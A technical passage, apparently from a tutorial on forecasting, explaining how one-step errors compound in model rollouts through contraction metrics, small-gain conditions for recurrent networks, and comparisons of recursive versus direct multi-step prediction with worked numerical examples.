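In general, a weighted norm comes from a symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive size, $\lVert v \rVert_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}$. Here M has 1 and 0.3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Entries off the diagonal allow weights on combinations of components. A Jacobian J has a gain of at most ρ in this norm if

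$$J^\top M J \preceq \rho^2 M$$

where the curved sign means that $v^\top(\cdot)v$ is no larger on the left than on the right for any vector v. If one M satisfies this for every Jacobian that the rollout can meet, with a ρ below 1, the system contracts and M defines a contraction metric.

For a single fixed matrix A with a spectral radius below 1, such an M always exists. Pick a number c between the spectral radius and 1, and form the sum

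$$M = I + \frac{A^\top A}{c^2} + \frac{(A^2)^\top A^2}{c^4} + \dots$$

The sum converges because the powers of A eventually shrink faster than those of c. Multiplying the sum by $A^\top$ on the left and A on the right shifts every term by one place, which gives $A^\top M A = c^2(M - I)$, which is at most $c^2 M$.

### The price of changing the yardstick

A bound in a weighted norm usually has to be translated back into ordinary units. Let $\underline{m}$ and $\overline{m}$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. The weighted size of a vector then lies between $\sqrt{\underline{m}}$ and $\sqrt{\overline{m}}$ times its ordinary size. A one-step error of ordinary size ε has a weighted size of at most $\sqrt{\overline{m}}\,\varepsilon$, so the weighted rollout error levels off at no more than $\sqrt{\overline{m}}\,\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. Dividing by $\sqrt{\underline{m}}$ turns this into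 ordinary distance:

$$e_t \le \sqrt{\frac{\overline{m}}{\underline{m}}}\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

The ratio under the root is the condition number of M. In the two-lag example this ratio is 1/0.3, so the extra factor is its square root, 1.83, and the limit on the stacked error is 0.12. The actual stacked error is (0.05, 0.05), which has size 0.07. If the contraction condition holds only in part of the state space, that part must contain a tube widened by the same factor.

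Changing the metric lowers the limit much more for the matrix J of the earlier sections, which turns (a, b) into (2b, a/8). With one-step errors of size 0.01, the ordinary formula gave a limit of 10.2 after ten steps. If the new metric weights the second component four times as heavily as the first, (0, 1) has size 4 and becomes (2, 0), of size 2, while (1, 0) has size 1 and becomes (0, 1/8), of size 0.5. Every error therefore halves at each step in this metric. The extra factor is 4, so the limit is 4 × 0.01/0.5, or 0.08, for a forecast of any length.

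Extreme weights can make ρ smaller but the bound worse. Suppose one model's forecast feeds a second model, but not the reverse. At each step, each model keeps 0.9 of its own error, and the second also picks up five times the first one's error. If the first model has a one-step error of 0.01 and the second has none, the first settles at an error of 0.1 and the second at 5 × 0.1/0.1, which is 5. A metric can weight the first model's error w times as heavily as the second's. With w equal to 50, ρ is 0.951 and the bound is about 10. With w equal to 1,000, ρ falls to 0.9025, close to the ideal 0.9, but the bound rises to about 103. For this reason, Tsukamoto and colleagues choose their metrics to minimise the steady-state bound, with the condition number as part of the objective.

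The example also shows that a chain of contracting models is contracting. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the general version in continuous time, which requires only that the first system have a limited influence on the second. The final error may still be large. In this example it is 500 times the one-step error, although each model alone would multiply that error by only 10.

### When the Jacobian changes from step to step

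A spectral radius below 1 at every step does not keep errors bounded when the Jacobians differ. Let a system alternate between two matrices:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All the eigenvalues of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are zero, and applying either matrix twice in a row eliminates any error. But $A_1$ turns (0, 1) into (2, 0), and $A_2$ turns (2, 0) into (0, 4). Each matrix moves the error into the component that the other doubles, so alternating them makes the error grow fourfold every two steps. Starting with $A_1$, an error of (0, 0.01) grows to a size of 10.24 after ten steps.

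Errors can also shrink even though the matrix at each step has a spectral radius above 1. Suppose one matrix doubles the first component of the error and cuts the second to a tenth, and the next matrix cuts the first to a tenth and doubles the second. Each has a spectral radius of 2, but after both steps every error is a fifth of its original size. The eigenvalues of the individual matrices therefore don't by themselves show whether errors will grow or shrink.

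A metric does not fall into this trap, because it has to make the error shrink from one step to the next in a consistent measure. For $A_1$ alone we could weight the second component heavily, and for $A_2$ alone the first. If the weights change with the steps, however, the condition must use the new weights for the outgoing error and the old weights for the incoming one:

$$J_t^\top M_{t+1} J_t \preceq \rho^2 M_t$$

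If the second component has a weight of 100 before $A_1$ and the first component has a weight of 100 before $A_2$, the error (0, 1) has size 100 and becomes (2, 0), which has size 200, so the measured error doubles again. Because the products grow without limit, no bounded choice of weights can eliminate this growth.

If the weights used to measure an error can shrink without limit, the weighted error can shrink even as the error itself grows. For example, if a number doubles at every step and its weighted size is its value divided by $4^t$, the weighted size halves at every step. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, therefore include two fixed limits on the weights in their definition of contraction. The lower limit guarantees that trajectories converge, and the upper limit makes that guarantee independent of when the system starts.

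The metric may also depend on the state. The distance between two states is then the length of a path between them, calculated by adding up small displacements, each weighted by the metric at that point on the path. The discrete-time theorem of Tsukamoto and colleagues covers this case and gives the same limit with the same square-root factor, where $\underline{m}$ and $\overline{m}$ are now the extremes over all states and times.

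### Contraction theory

The idea that a map which shrinks every distance has a single fixed point goes back to Banach in 1922. Lohmiller and Slotine gave the nonlinear theory its present form and name in *On contraction analysis for non-linear systems* (1998). They test whether an infinitesimal displacement between neighboring trajectories shrinks in some metric. A path of such displacements joins any two trajectories, so if the displacements shrink everywhere, the whole path shrinks.

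The special case in which M is constant is older. *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012) identifies it as Demidovich's condition, from Russian work of the 1960s. This case is simpler to use because it requires only one matrix for the whole state space.

Contraction concerns the distance between trajectories, whereas classical stability theory usually concerns their distance from one resting state or reference trajectory. The difference matters for forecasting. Tran and colleagues construct a system in which every trajectory converges to the same moving reference point. At each step, the state's distance from the reference halves, and its direction turns by an angle, in radians, equal to the old distance. Two states on the same side of the reference, at distances of 100 and 103.14, start 3.14 apart. After one step they are at distances of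 50 and 51.57 but on opposite sides, because the second has turned half a circle further than the first, so they are now 101.57 apart. Both still converge to the reference, but a forecast that began 3.14 off would have been badly wrong before then. If the states start farther from the reference, the same initial gap can produce an error of any size.

Trajectories may also converge on each other without staying bounded. In another of Tran and colleagues' examples, each state is half the previous one minus a term that grows with time. Every trajectory goes to minus infinity, but each step halves the gap between any two of them. The error can therefore stay bounded even when the forecast is unbounded, as it is for a steadily growing quantity.

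For smooth maps in discrete time, Tran and colleagues prove that contraction over the whole state space is equivalent to a statement with no metric in it. There must be a constant K of at least 1 and a ρ below 1 such that, after k steps, any two trajectories are at most

$$K \rho^k$$

times their starting distance apart. The constant K leaves room for transient growth, in which the distance rises at first before it falls. A metric removes the temporary rise by measuring it differently, and the square root of the condition number puts it back when we return to ordinary distance.

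### Treating the one-step error as an input

A second line of work starts from systems that outside inputs push around. Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, set out several notions of stability of trajectories with respect to one another, in a form compatible with the established theory of input-to-state stability. The one that matters here, incremental input-to-state stability, takes two copies of a system with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and inputs $u_t$ and $u'_t$, and requires that

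$$\lVert x_t - x'_t \rVert \le \beta(\lVert x_0 - x'_0 \rVert,\, t) + \gamma\!\left(\max_{s<t} \lVert u_s - u'_s \rVert\right)$$

for all starting states and all inputs. The function β gives the effect of the starting distance and fades to zero as t grows. The function γ is zero when the inputs agree and increases with the largest difference between them.

To apply this to forecasting, let the system be the learned model with an input added at each step, $x_{t+1} = G(x_t) + u_t$. The system produces the rollout when $u_t = 0$ and the true trajectory when $u_t = F(x_t) - G(x_t)$, which corrects the model's error at each step. The rollout and the true trajectory are therefore two runs of the same system whose inputs differ by the one-step error at the true state. If the model has this property, the rollout error is at most $\beta(e_0, t) + \gamma(\varepsilon)$ for any horizon.

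Contraction implies the property when the input is simply added to the state, as it is here. The metric bound already has the right form, with

$$\beta(e_0, t) = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{m}}{\underline{m}}}\,\rho^t e_0, \qquad \gamma(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{m}}{\underline{m}}}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

When an input acts in a more complicated way, keeping the error bounded also requires a limit on the system's response to that input. *Backstepping design for incremental stability* (2010) sets this limit in continuous time with a contraction metric "with respect to states and inputs", and proves that the existence of such a metric implies incremental input-to-state stability. The same extension covers inputs that the forecaster must guess. For example, a model of a building's temperature may keep half of its old error at each step and respond to the outdoor temperature with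 a coefficient of 0.2. If the outdoor forecast is always 3 degrees too high, it adds 0.6 degrees of error at each step, and the accumulated effect approaches 1.2 degrees, on top of the effect of the model's own errors.

The converse fails. A system can keep its errors bounded without contracting at a fixed rate. Tran and colleagues give the map

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+1}}$$

as an example of slow convergence. Its slope is 1 at zero and less than 1 elsewhere, so no ρ below 1 works near zero. Still, two states a distance d apart come out at most $d/\sqrt{1+d^2/4}$ apart, which is always less than d. Large gaps close quickly and small ones hardly at all.

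Suppose this is the true map, the true state is 0, and the model's prediction is too high by 0.01 at every step. The rollout rises until the damping offsets this error, at about 0.28, which is 28 times the one-step error. Reducing the one-step error tenfold, to 0.001, lowers the limit only to about 0.13. For a small one-step error ε, the limit is approximately the cube root of 2ε. In a contracting system, by contrast, the bound on the long forecast's error is proportional to ε, so reducing ε tenfold also reduces the bound tenfold.

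The term γ(ε) uses the largest one-step error so far, even if it happened long ago. Contraction gives a finer result, because each old error fades at the same rate as an initial error. With ρ = 0.9 in ordinary distance, the effect of a single error of size 1 falls to 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. A model that does badly in rare situations, such as a storm in a river forecast, can therefore recover, as long as the error has not moved the rollout outside the region where it contracts.

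### Contraction on average, or after a burn-in

Requiring every step to contract excludes systems that expand at some steps but contract overall. One example is the system from the previous section whose gains alternate between 1.1 and 0.9. With a one-step error of 0.01, its rollout error rises slowly, then settles into alternating between 1.9 and 2.1.

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, state a condition that fits such cases. They assume a "burn-in" period in which the product of successive Jacobians may differ from its long-run trend, but only by a fixed factor:

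$$\lVert J_{t+k-1} \cdots J_{t+1} J_t \rVert \le a\,e^{\lambda k}$$

for every starting time t and every number of steps k. Here λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small differences grow, and the constant a, at least 1, allows for overshoot.

A negative λ then bounds the rollout error, and the proof needs no approximation if the condition holds on a convex region that contains all the trajectories involved. Start a fresh rollout of G from every true state. The fresh rollout that starts at $x_i$ is, after one step, within ε of $x_{i+1}$, where the next one starts. From there to the final time T, this gap grows by at most a factor of $a\,e^{\lambda(T-1-i)}$. The original rollout and the true state at time T are the two ends of a chain of such gaps, so

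$$e_T \le \varepsilon \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} a\,e^{\lambda k} \le \frac{a\,\varepsilon}{1-e^{\lambda}}$$

In the alternating example, $e^\lambda$ is $\sqrt{0.99}$ and a is about 1.106, which gives a limit of 2.2.

Gonzalez and colleagues compute all the steps of a recurrent network in parallel by guessing the whole trajectory and then removing its residuals, which are the differences between each guessed state and the state the network would produce from the previous one. A rollout of an imperfect model is such a guess for the true system, and its one-step errors are the residuals. Their bound on the distance between a guess and the solution contains the same geometric sum as the error formula, with $e^\lambda$ as the gain and $a$ as an extra factor. They also prove a bound in the other direction. If $\lambda$ is positive, the trajectory error can grow exponentially with length even when the residuals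 are small.

The overshoot limit must hold from every starting time, which a negative Lyapunov exponent alone does not guarantee. For example, a one-dimensional system could have a gain of 2 for one step and 1/4 for one step, then 2 for two steps and 1/4 for two steps, then three of each, and so on. Over the long run, differences are multiplied by 0.71 per step on average, so the exponent is −0.35. But a constant one-step error of 0.01 accumulates to at least 10.2 during the block of ten doublings and to more than 10,000 during the block of twenty, and these peaks grow without limit as the blocks lengthen.

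*Forecasting causal dynamics with universal reservoirs* (Grigoryeva, Louw and Ortega, 2024) gives an error bound for recurrent networks that assumes only that the Lyapunov exponent exists. Even when the exponent is negative, the bound on the linearised error retains an exponential factor. The factor's rate can be made arbitrarily small, but a smaller rate may come with a larger constant in front, and that constant also depends on the starting state.

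With the uniform limit, contraction after a burn-in has the same form as the $K\rho^k$ of Tran and colleagues, so for smooth maps that satisfy it everywhere, there is a metric in which every step contracts. Either property can then be checked, whichever is easier. The matrix J doubles errors in one direction, but two steps together multiply every error by exactly 1/4. Over those two steps, a one-step error of 0.01 adds at most 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so the error at even steps stays below 0.03/(1 − 0.25) = 0.04. This bound can be found without constructing such a metric.

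*Contraction After Small Transients* (2015) studies a related relaxation of contraction, in which trajectories may move apart briefly before converging. They still converge to a unique equilibrium if there is one, and under a periodic input the system still settles into behavior with the same period as the input. In some systems this weaker property appears just as a changing parameter is about to destroy contraction altogether, so a forecaster who relies on it may have little margin for further change in that parameter.

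### The feedback trap in recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps an internal state s, which it updates from each new observation y, and it reads its prediction off that state:

$$s_t = R(s_{t-1},\, y_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{y}_t = h(s_t)$$

Builders usually want the effect of such a network's starting state to fade. For this purpose, Grigoryeva and colleagues define the echo state property, which requires each bounded history of inputs to fit exactly one history of internal states. The network has this property if R contracts in its first argument and both the states and the inputs stay within a bounded, closed set. Two copies of the network that start in different states and receive the same inputs then end up in the same state. Nobody knows the correct internal state at the start of a forecast, but one can start the network in any state, and a long enough stretch of real observations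 will bring it to the correct one.

The property concerns a network under *given* inputs. In a rollout the inputs are no longer given. The network's own prediction takes the place of y, so a change in the internal state alters the next input, which alters the internal state again. Substituting $h(s)$ for y gives the closed-loop map

$$\Phi(s) = R(s,\, h(s))$$

and the chain rule gives its Jacobian:

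$$D\Phi = \frac{\partial R}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}$$

The echo state property concerns the first term. The second is the feedback path, and it exists only in the rollout.

A network with one internal number is enough to show the trap. Measure everything as a deviation from its normal level, and let

$$s_t = 0.5\,s_{t-1} + 0.4\,y_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{y}_t = 1.5\,s_t$$

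Under given inputs, an error in the internal state halves at each step, so it shrinks about a thousandfold in ten steps. If the real series stays at its normal level, so that every y is 0, the network's one-step error settles at zero. In a rollout, however, the closed-loop Jacobian is 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 1.1, so an error of 0.01 in the internal state grows to 1.17 after 50 steps. No test on true inputs from that series can reveal this growth, because the true inputs correct the network at every step.

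An unstable closed loop is sometimes correct. The same network also predicts, without error, a series that grows by 10% a step, for which a gain of 1.1 is correct. But we cannot determine from a record of a constant series which kind of system we have.

Echo state networks are especially prone to this problem. In the usual design, the builder sets the internal connections at random, scales them so that the influence of the network's starting state fades, and trains only the readout h. The echo state property is therefore fixed before training begins, but training determines $\partial h/\partial s$ and therefore whether the loop is stable.

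A sufficient condition for a stable loop follows from the closed-loop Jacobian. Let α be a limit on the norm of $\partial R/\partial s$, $L_y$ a limit on that of $\partial R/\partial y$, and $L_h$ a limit on that of $\partial h/\partial s$. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product at most the product, so the closed loop contracts if

$$\alpha + L_y L_h < 1$$

Control engineers call this kind of requirement a small-gain condition. The influence of the network's past states must decay quickly enough that errors fed back through its predictions do not grow without bound.

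The condition also limits the rollout error. Take the internal states that the network would have under true inputs as the "true trajectory" of the tube theorem, and Φ as the one-step model. Suppose that the network's predictions under true inputs are off by at most ε. As Grigoryeva and colleagues show, replacing the true observation by that prediction changes the next internal state by at most $L_y\varepsilon$. The internal error therefore levels off at no more than $L_y\varepsilon/(1 - \alpha - L_yL_h)$. The readout multiplies this by at most $L_h$, and the prediction error under true inputs adds another ε. Together they come to

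$$\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert \le \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha-L_y L_h}\;\varepsilon$$

If the readout coefficient in the example is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the closed-loop gain is 0.5 + 0.48, or 0.98. The loop is barely stable, and the error can grow to 0.5/0.02, or 25, times the error under true inputs. A network that is off by 0.01 with true inputs can therefore be off by 0.25 in a long rollout, and a constant error in one direction produces that value.

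The small-gain condition ignores signs. With a readout coefficient of −1.5, the feedback opposes the internal state, and the closed-loop Jacobian is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Errors then shrink about tenfold per step, although the sum of the norms is still 1.1. For larger networks, the norm of the full closed-loop Jacobian, or its gain in a suitable metric, is therefore a better test than the three separate limits. Either test has to cover every state in the tube, which is hard to verify for a trained network. Choosing an architecture that contracts by design avoids much of this work, as long as the guarantee covers the closed loop and not only the network under given inputs.

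## Choosing between repeated short steps and direct long-range prediction

To forecast the next H steps, a builder has three main options:

1. Train a one-step model on its one-step errors and roll it out.
2. Train a separate direct predictor for each horizon, one for tomorrow, one for the day after and so on. Each reads only real observations, so no prediction ever becomes an input.
3. Train a one-step model on a multi-step loss. The training procedure rolls the model out for H steps and adjusts it until the total error over all H steps is small. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error*, examine a version that weights the errors.

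Direct prediction avoids feeding the model's errors back into it, but the true system can still magnify an error in the starting measurement. A multi-step loss keeps the feedback, but training the model on its own outputs can change how strongly it amplifies its errors. Apart from that effect, the choice depends on which option learns the most from limited data.

### When the model sees the whole state

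Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, answer this question for linear systems. The next state is a matrix times the current state, plus the effect of a control input and random noise, and the matrix has a spectral radius below 1. Each predictor is a linear function of the current observation and the planned inputs, fitted to a record of N steps. Its mean squared error, summed over the horizon, is the sum of unavoidable noise and an excess from estimating the coefficients. When the whole state is observed, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/N for all three options, but the constant differs.

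A system with one number shows why. Let each value be half the previous one plus noise of variance 1, and let the horizon be two steps. The paper's formulas then give these excess errors, in units of 1/N:

| Option | One step ahead | Two steps ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model, rolled out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One-step model, two-step loss | 1.19 | 1.19 | 2.38 |
| Direct predictors | 1.00 | 1.75 | 2.75 |

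The rollout estimates the coefficient 0.5 from neighboring values and squares it. Near 0.5, squaring barely changes the size of a small error, so the second step is no worse than the first. The direct predictor estimates the two-step coefficient, 0.25, by comparing values two steps apart. Each comparison contains the noise of two steps, and successive comparisons share some of that noise, so they provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. The two-step loss fits only one coefficient, but it includes these noisier comparisons in the estimate.

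Somalwar and colleagues prove that this order holds for every system of this kind. One-step fitting extracts all the information in a long record about the coefficients, so errors from later steps can only add noise. The direct predictor's disadvantage also grows with the horizon H, because the control-input term in its error formula is H times as large as in the rollout's. In the paper's test system, with two state components, one control input and a horizon of five, the one-step model has 6 coefficients and the direct predictor has 70. Twenty of those 70 multiply inputs that arrive too late to affect the predicted state. For simplicity, the paper does not fix these 20 at zero, which makes direct prediction look somewhat worse than it has to.

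Simulations with 2,500 datasets for each of three versions of this system matched the formulas. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *Learning with Imperfect Models* that the rollout's advantage shrinks as the spectral radius approaches 1. The 2026 paper finds that this holds only for systems whose state is a single number. In larger systems, the advantage persists as long as some component of the state fades faster.

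The rollout's advantage over direct prediction is often small in practice. In the one-number example, unavoidable noise contributes 2.25 to the total squared error. With 100 observations, the total is about 2.270 for the rollout and 2.278 for the direct predictors. Direct prediction therefore increases the error by about a third of a percent, and by less with more data. The gap becomes serious with short records, long horizons and many inputs.

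### When part of the state is hidden

More data does not help a model that lacks part of the state. Suppose that a temperature anomaly keeps 0.9 of its size each day, and that thermometer noise makes up a fifth of the variance of the readings. The best coefficient for predicting tomorrow's reading from today's is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The factor 0.8 discounts today's reading for its noise. A direct prediction ten days ahead applies this discount only once, so its best coefficient is $0.8 \times 0.9^{10}$, about 0.28. The rollout applies the discount ten times, which gives a coefficient of $0.72^{10}$, about 0.04, and discards most of the information in today's reading about day 10.

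A one-step coefficient of 0.88 would forecast day 10 correctly but tomorrow incorrectly. Training with a multi-step loss produces a compromise between such values, while direct predictors can use the best coefficient for each day.

For this reason, the order of the three options reverses when part of the state is hidden. With unlimited data, direct prediction achieves the smallest multi-step error possible for any linear rule. Training on the multi-step loss minimises the same error, but only over rules that repeat a single step, so its error cannot be smaller than that of direct prediction. One-step training chooses among the same repeated rules by a different criterion, so its error cannot be smaller than that of multi-step training. *Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models* (2026) proves that, for a class of models used in control, dropping the recursive structure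 similarly cannot raise the best attainable multi-step squared error. Neither result guarantees that a short record is enough to find the best direct predictor.

Hidden components can also make a rollout too persistent. In an example from Somalwar and colleagues, a state has two components, each of which keeps 0.9 of its size per step. The second also adds its full value to the first, and the forecaster sees only the first, with some noise. Working out the long-run coefficients and squared errors from the paper's matrices gives:

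| Steps ahead | Rollout's coefficient | Best direct coefficient | Rollout's squared error | Direct squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 146 | 136 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 283 | 233 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 342 | 262 |

Always forecasting the long-run average would give an error of 270, so by step 20 the rollout is less accurate than that constant forecast. The visible component changes little from one step to the next because the hidden component keeps influencing it, so the one-step fit gives a coefficient of 0.99. The rollout applies this coefficient at every step and therefore predicts persistence long after the hidden component's influence has faded.

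These results apply to predictors that use only the current observation. Past observations reveal part of the hidden state, so a longer input window is worth trying before giving up on rollouts. Somalwar and colleagues also ran a small test on a nonlinear system, with 200 datasets of 300 steps and horizons from 5 to 25, and found the same two orderings. This was a mild case of nonlinearity, since adding the square of one variable to the state makes the system linear apart from the noise.

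### Forecasts that choose actions

A controller that plans with a model needs forecasts that lead to good actions, and a small average error does not guarantee this. Somalwar and colleagues tested controllers that plan 20 steps ahead, apply the first action and then plan again. When the whole state was visible, control performance approached its optimum fastest with the ordinary one-step model. In the same setting, the model trained on a multi-step loss did worse than the direct predictor, although its forecasts should be more accurate according to the theory.

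The differences were larger when part of the state was hidden. In one test system, the ordinary one-step model produced an unstable controller when data were scarce. In another, whose visible component faded more slowly, only the direct predictor stabilised the system. According to the paper, the slowest-fading directions dominate long-range errors and also determine stability. These are numerical examples, and the paper has no theorem about when the failure occurs.

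Direct prediction for control has to take the planned actions into account. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) trains a separate function for each horizon, which takes the starting state and the sequence of actions up to that horizon. When the program needs an intermediate state to choose its next action, it also predicts that state directly from the starting state.

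One paper bounds the error in predicted total reward for a one-step model and for a multi-step model, which has a separate function for each prediction length. With the one-step model, an early mistake affects every later state, so for a horizon of eight the main error term appears 28 times in the bound, compared with 7 times for the multi-step model. Both bounds are upper limits, so the actual errors may differ by a different ratio. The improvement also requires that the prediction error grow only slowly with the horizon, which the paper shows for a particular class of networks. In three standard control tasks, averaged over 100 runs, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model. Training eight functions takes eight times the computation of training one, but the total running time never doubled, because planning takes equally long with either model.

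### Bias and variance

A common rule in forecasting is that recursion has high bias and low variance, and that direct prediction has the opposite. Green, Day and colleagues (2025) dispute this rule in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*. They split the expected squared error into unavoidable noise, a structural gap (how far the best model of a given type falls short of the best possible forecast) and estimation variance (how much the fitted model varies with the data).

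Green and colleagues prove that running a linear one-step rule twice can reproduce any linear two-step rule that reads the same two past values, so recursion adds no structural gap in this case. For example, running the one-step rule $y_t - 0.5y_{t-1}$ twice gives the two-step rule $0.5y_t - 0.5y_{t-1}$.

This result is consistent with the bias that Somalwar and colleagues found, because training on one-step errors may not find the equivalent one-step rule even though it exists. The proof also covers only a single horizon, and the thermometer example shows that one rule usually cannot be the best for every horizon. The result does not extend to all linear models either. A model that predicts the next value by multiplying the current one by $b$ has a two-step coefficient of $b^2$, which cannot be negative, while a direct predictor's coefficient can be.

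In nonlinear models, recursion can even reduce the structural gap. If a one-step rule contains the product $y_t y_{t-1}$, running it twice also produces terms in $y_t^2$ and $y_t^2 y_{t-1}$. A direct predictor with the same three terms as the one-step rule lacks these. Whether the recursive or the direct predictor comes closer to the true relationship depends on the data.

The variance part of the rule fails too, because repetition can magnify an error in the fitted coefficients. A one-step coefficient b becomes $b^{10}$ after ten steps, so a small error in b is multiplied by about $10b^9$. An error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0002 at b = 0.5 but grows to about 0.04 at b = 0.9. Recursion therefore has very low variance in strongly damped systems, but not in persistent ones.

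Green and colleagues tested small neural networks on ETTm1, a standard dataset from electricity transformers, using 50 past values to forecast two steps ahead. Given enough data, the recursive networks had lower error than the direct ones, but their error varied more between runs at every sample size. This is the reverse of the rule. However, the networks were deliberately restricted to two hidden units, the setting in which running a network twice adds the most flexibility. The result is therefore a counterexample to the rule, but it doesn't show that recursion is usually less biased. In Green and colleagues' simulations of linear systems, randomness in the system itself favored recursion and heavy measurement noise favored direct prediction, which agrees better with Somalwar and colleagues.

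### Feeding back an average

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average outcome. Feeding that average back as input adds no bias in a linear system, but in a nonlinear one it can bias the forecast even if every one-step prediction is the correct average.

Suppose the next value will be 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the system then squares it. After two steps the value is 0 or 4, so the average is 2. A rollout predicts the average, 1, for the first step and squares it, which gives 1. More data for the one-step model would not fix this error, because squaring the average does not give the average of the squares. A direct two-step predictor would learn the correct answer, 2. A rollout would also get 2 if it drew many samples of the next value, ran each one forward and averaged only at the end.

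Sampling lets a forecaster keep the short steps, which help greatly in some systems. *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026) tested models that plan billiard shots by predicting where the balls will go. The paper's model, which samples the motion step by step, succeeded in 78% of trials, close to the 84% of a planner that used the simulator. A model that predicted the final positions directly succeeded in 4%, although it could evaluate 27 times as many shots per minute. One that generated the whole trajectory at once succeeded in 8%. Each collision follows simple rules, but the map from the first strike to the final position combines many collisions and is much harder to learn.

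The 78% overstates the benefit of short steps, because the models also differed in how they represented uncertainty. The jumping model used a mixture of bell curves. A step-by-step model with the same kind of output succeeded in 24% of trials, still six times the jumping model's rate. A step-by-step model that fed back a single predicted value reached 36%, so sampling from a distribution helped only when the distribution was flexible enough.

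### A longer time step

A rollout can also use fewer, longer steps, a compromise between many short steps and one direct jump. A longer step lowers the error limit if the model makes a smaller error in one call than the short steps would have accumulated. For example, under the error recurrence with a gain of 0.9 and a one-step error of 0.01, five short steps accumulate an error of up to 0.041, and the limit for an endless rollout is 0.1. A model that covers the same five steps in one call, with the corresponding gain of $0.9^5$, has the same limit if its own error per call is 0.041. If its error is 0.03, the limit falls to 0.073.

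Parthipan, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps*, found that longer steps can improve ocean forecasts. They trained seven versions of a generative model on 25 years of ocean data, with steps from 1 to 84 days. For every quantity they measured, forecasts up to about six months ahead improved as the step grew from 1 to 28 days. As the step grew beyond 28 days, forecasts of global sea surface temperature got worse while others continued to improve.

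Taking fewer steps gives errors fewer chances to feed back, but this only partly explained why the models with longer steps were more stable. When the researchers ran several models for 4,700 steps each, the 1-day model soon became unstable and the 7-day model's coldest water drifted to about −65 °C. The 28-day and 84-day models stayed close to realistic temperatures, even though they simulated 360 and 1,081 years.

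Parthipan and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of longer steps to the training data. Two similar ocean states are still similar a day later, but may differ widely after a month. Training on such cases discourages overconfident predictions and acts as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. To test this, they trained models with different steps on Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, and checked single predictions on unfamiliar states, without any rollout. The difference between performance on training data and on new data shrank as the step got longer.

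A 28-day model does not show what happens between its steps, although a second model could fill in the missing days. The range of possible outcomes also becomes more complicated as the step grows, so the model may need more capacity. This probably explains why temperature forecasts were worse with steps longer than 28 days. A model whose step is longer than the period over which the system is predictable can only reproduce the system's long-run statistics. The paper recommends starting with a short step and lengthening it as long as the model does clearly worse on validation data than on training data and the validation forecasts keep improving. Even the 28-day model was less accurate for global sea surface temperature than SEAS5, ECMWF's seasonal forecasting system.

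| Situation | Suitable option | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives the whole state and has the right form | One-step model with one-step training, rolled out | Errors feed back into the input |
| Part of the state is hidden or measurements are noisy, and only certain horizons matter | Direct predictor for each horizon | More to learn from the same data, and no forecast past the longest horizon |
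| Part of the state is hidden, but the forecast must run to any length | One-step model with past values as input and a multi-step loss | A compromise between horizons |
| The outcome depends on a chain of simple events, such as collisions | Short steps that feed back samples | Many runs per forecast |
| A short-step model overfits or drifts, and coarse timing is enough | Longer time step | Less detail in time, and a harder prediction at each step |

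## Measuring error growth in a trained predictor

In the examples so far, we could calculate the gain from a formula. A neural network's gain changes from state to state, so we have to measure it to know how errors grow. The measurements below are ordered roughly by how much computation they take, from least to most. The first two only require running the model, and most of the others also require its derivatives.

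### One-step error and twin rollouts

The first measurement is the one-step error on held-out true states that cover all the conditions in which the model will run. The average size of this error is not enough, because the error formula uses the largest one-step error. Averaging the signed error vectors reveals any constant bias, which accumulates faster than random errors. Comparing the errors at consecutive steps shows whether the model keeps repeating the same error.

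The next step is to run the model twice, once from a held-out state and once from a slightly perturbed copy, and record the distance between the two rollouts at every step. If the distance grows exponentially, its logarithm follows a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. For example, a distance that rises from 0.001 to 0.008 in 20 steps has grown by about 11% a step. This test requires no record of what the real system did next, because it compares the model only with itself.

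The logarithm of the gap between two rollouts stops growing linearly once they are far apart. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, avoid this by rescaling. They start two runs of the Lorenz 96 system 0.0001 apart. After every step they record the factor by which the gap has grown, then move the second run back to 0.0001 from the first, keeping the gap's new direction. They discard an initial stretch, average the logarithms of the growth factors over a fixed window, and report the mean and spread over 20 starting states. The same procedure works for a neural network and for the numerical solver that produced its training data, so their growth rates can be compared directly.

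A random perturbation can miss the directions in which errors grow fastest. Winkler and Denhard (2025) point out in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* that random noise in weather models does not necessarily grow at first, and may take days to turn into large-scale patterns that do. The model's own one-step error is therefore worth using as a perturbation too, since a rollout will contain that error.

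### The largest stretch in a single step

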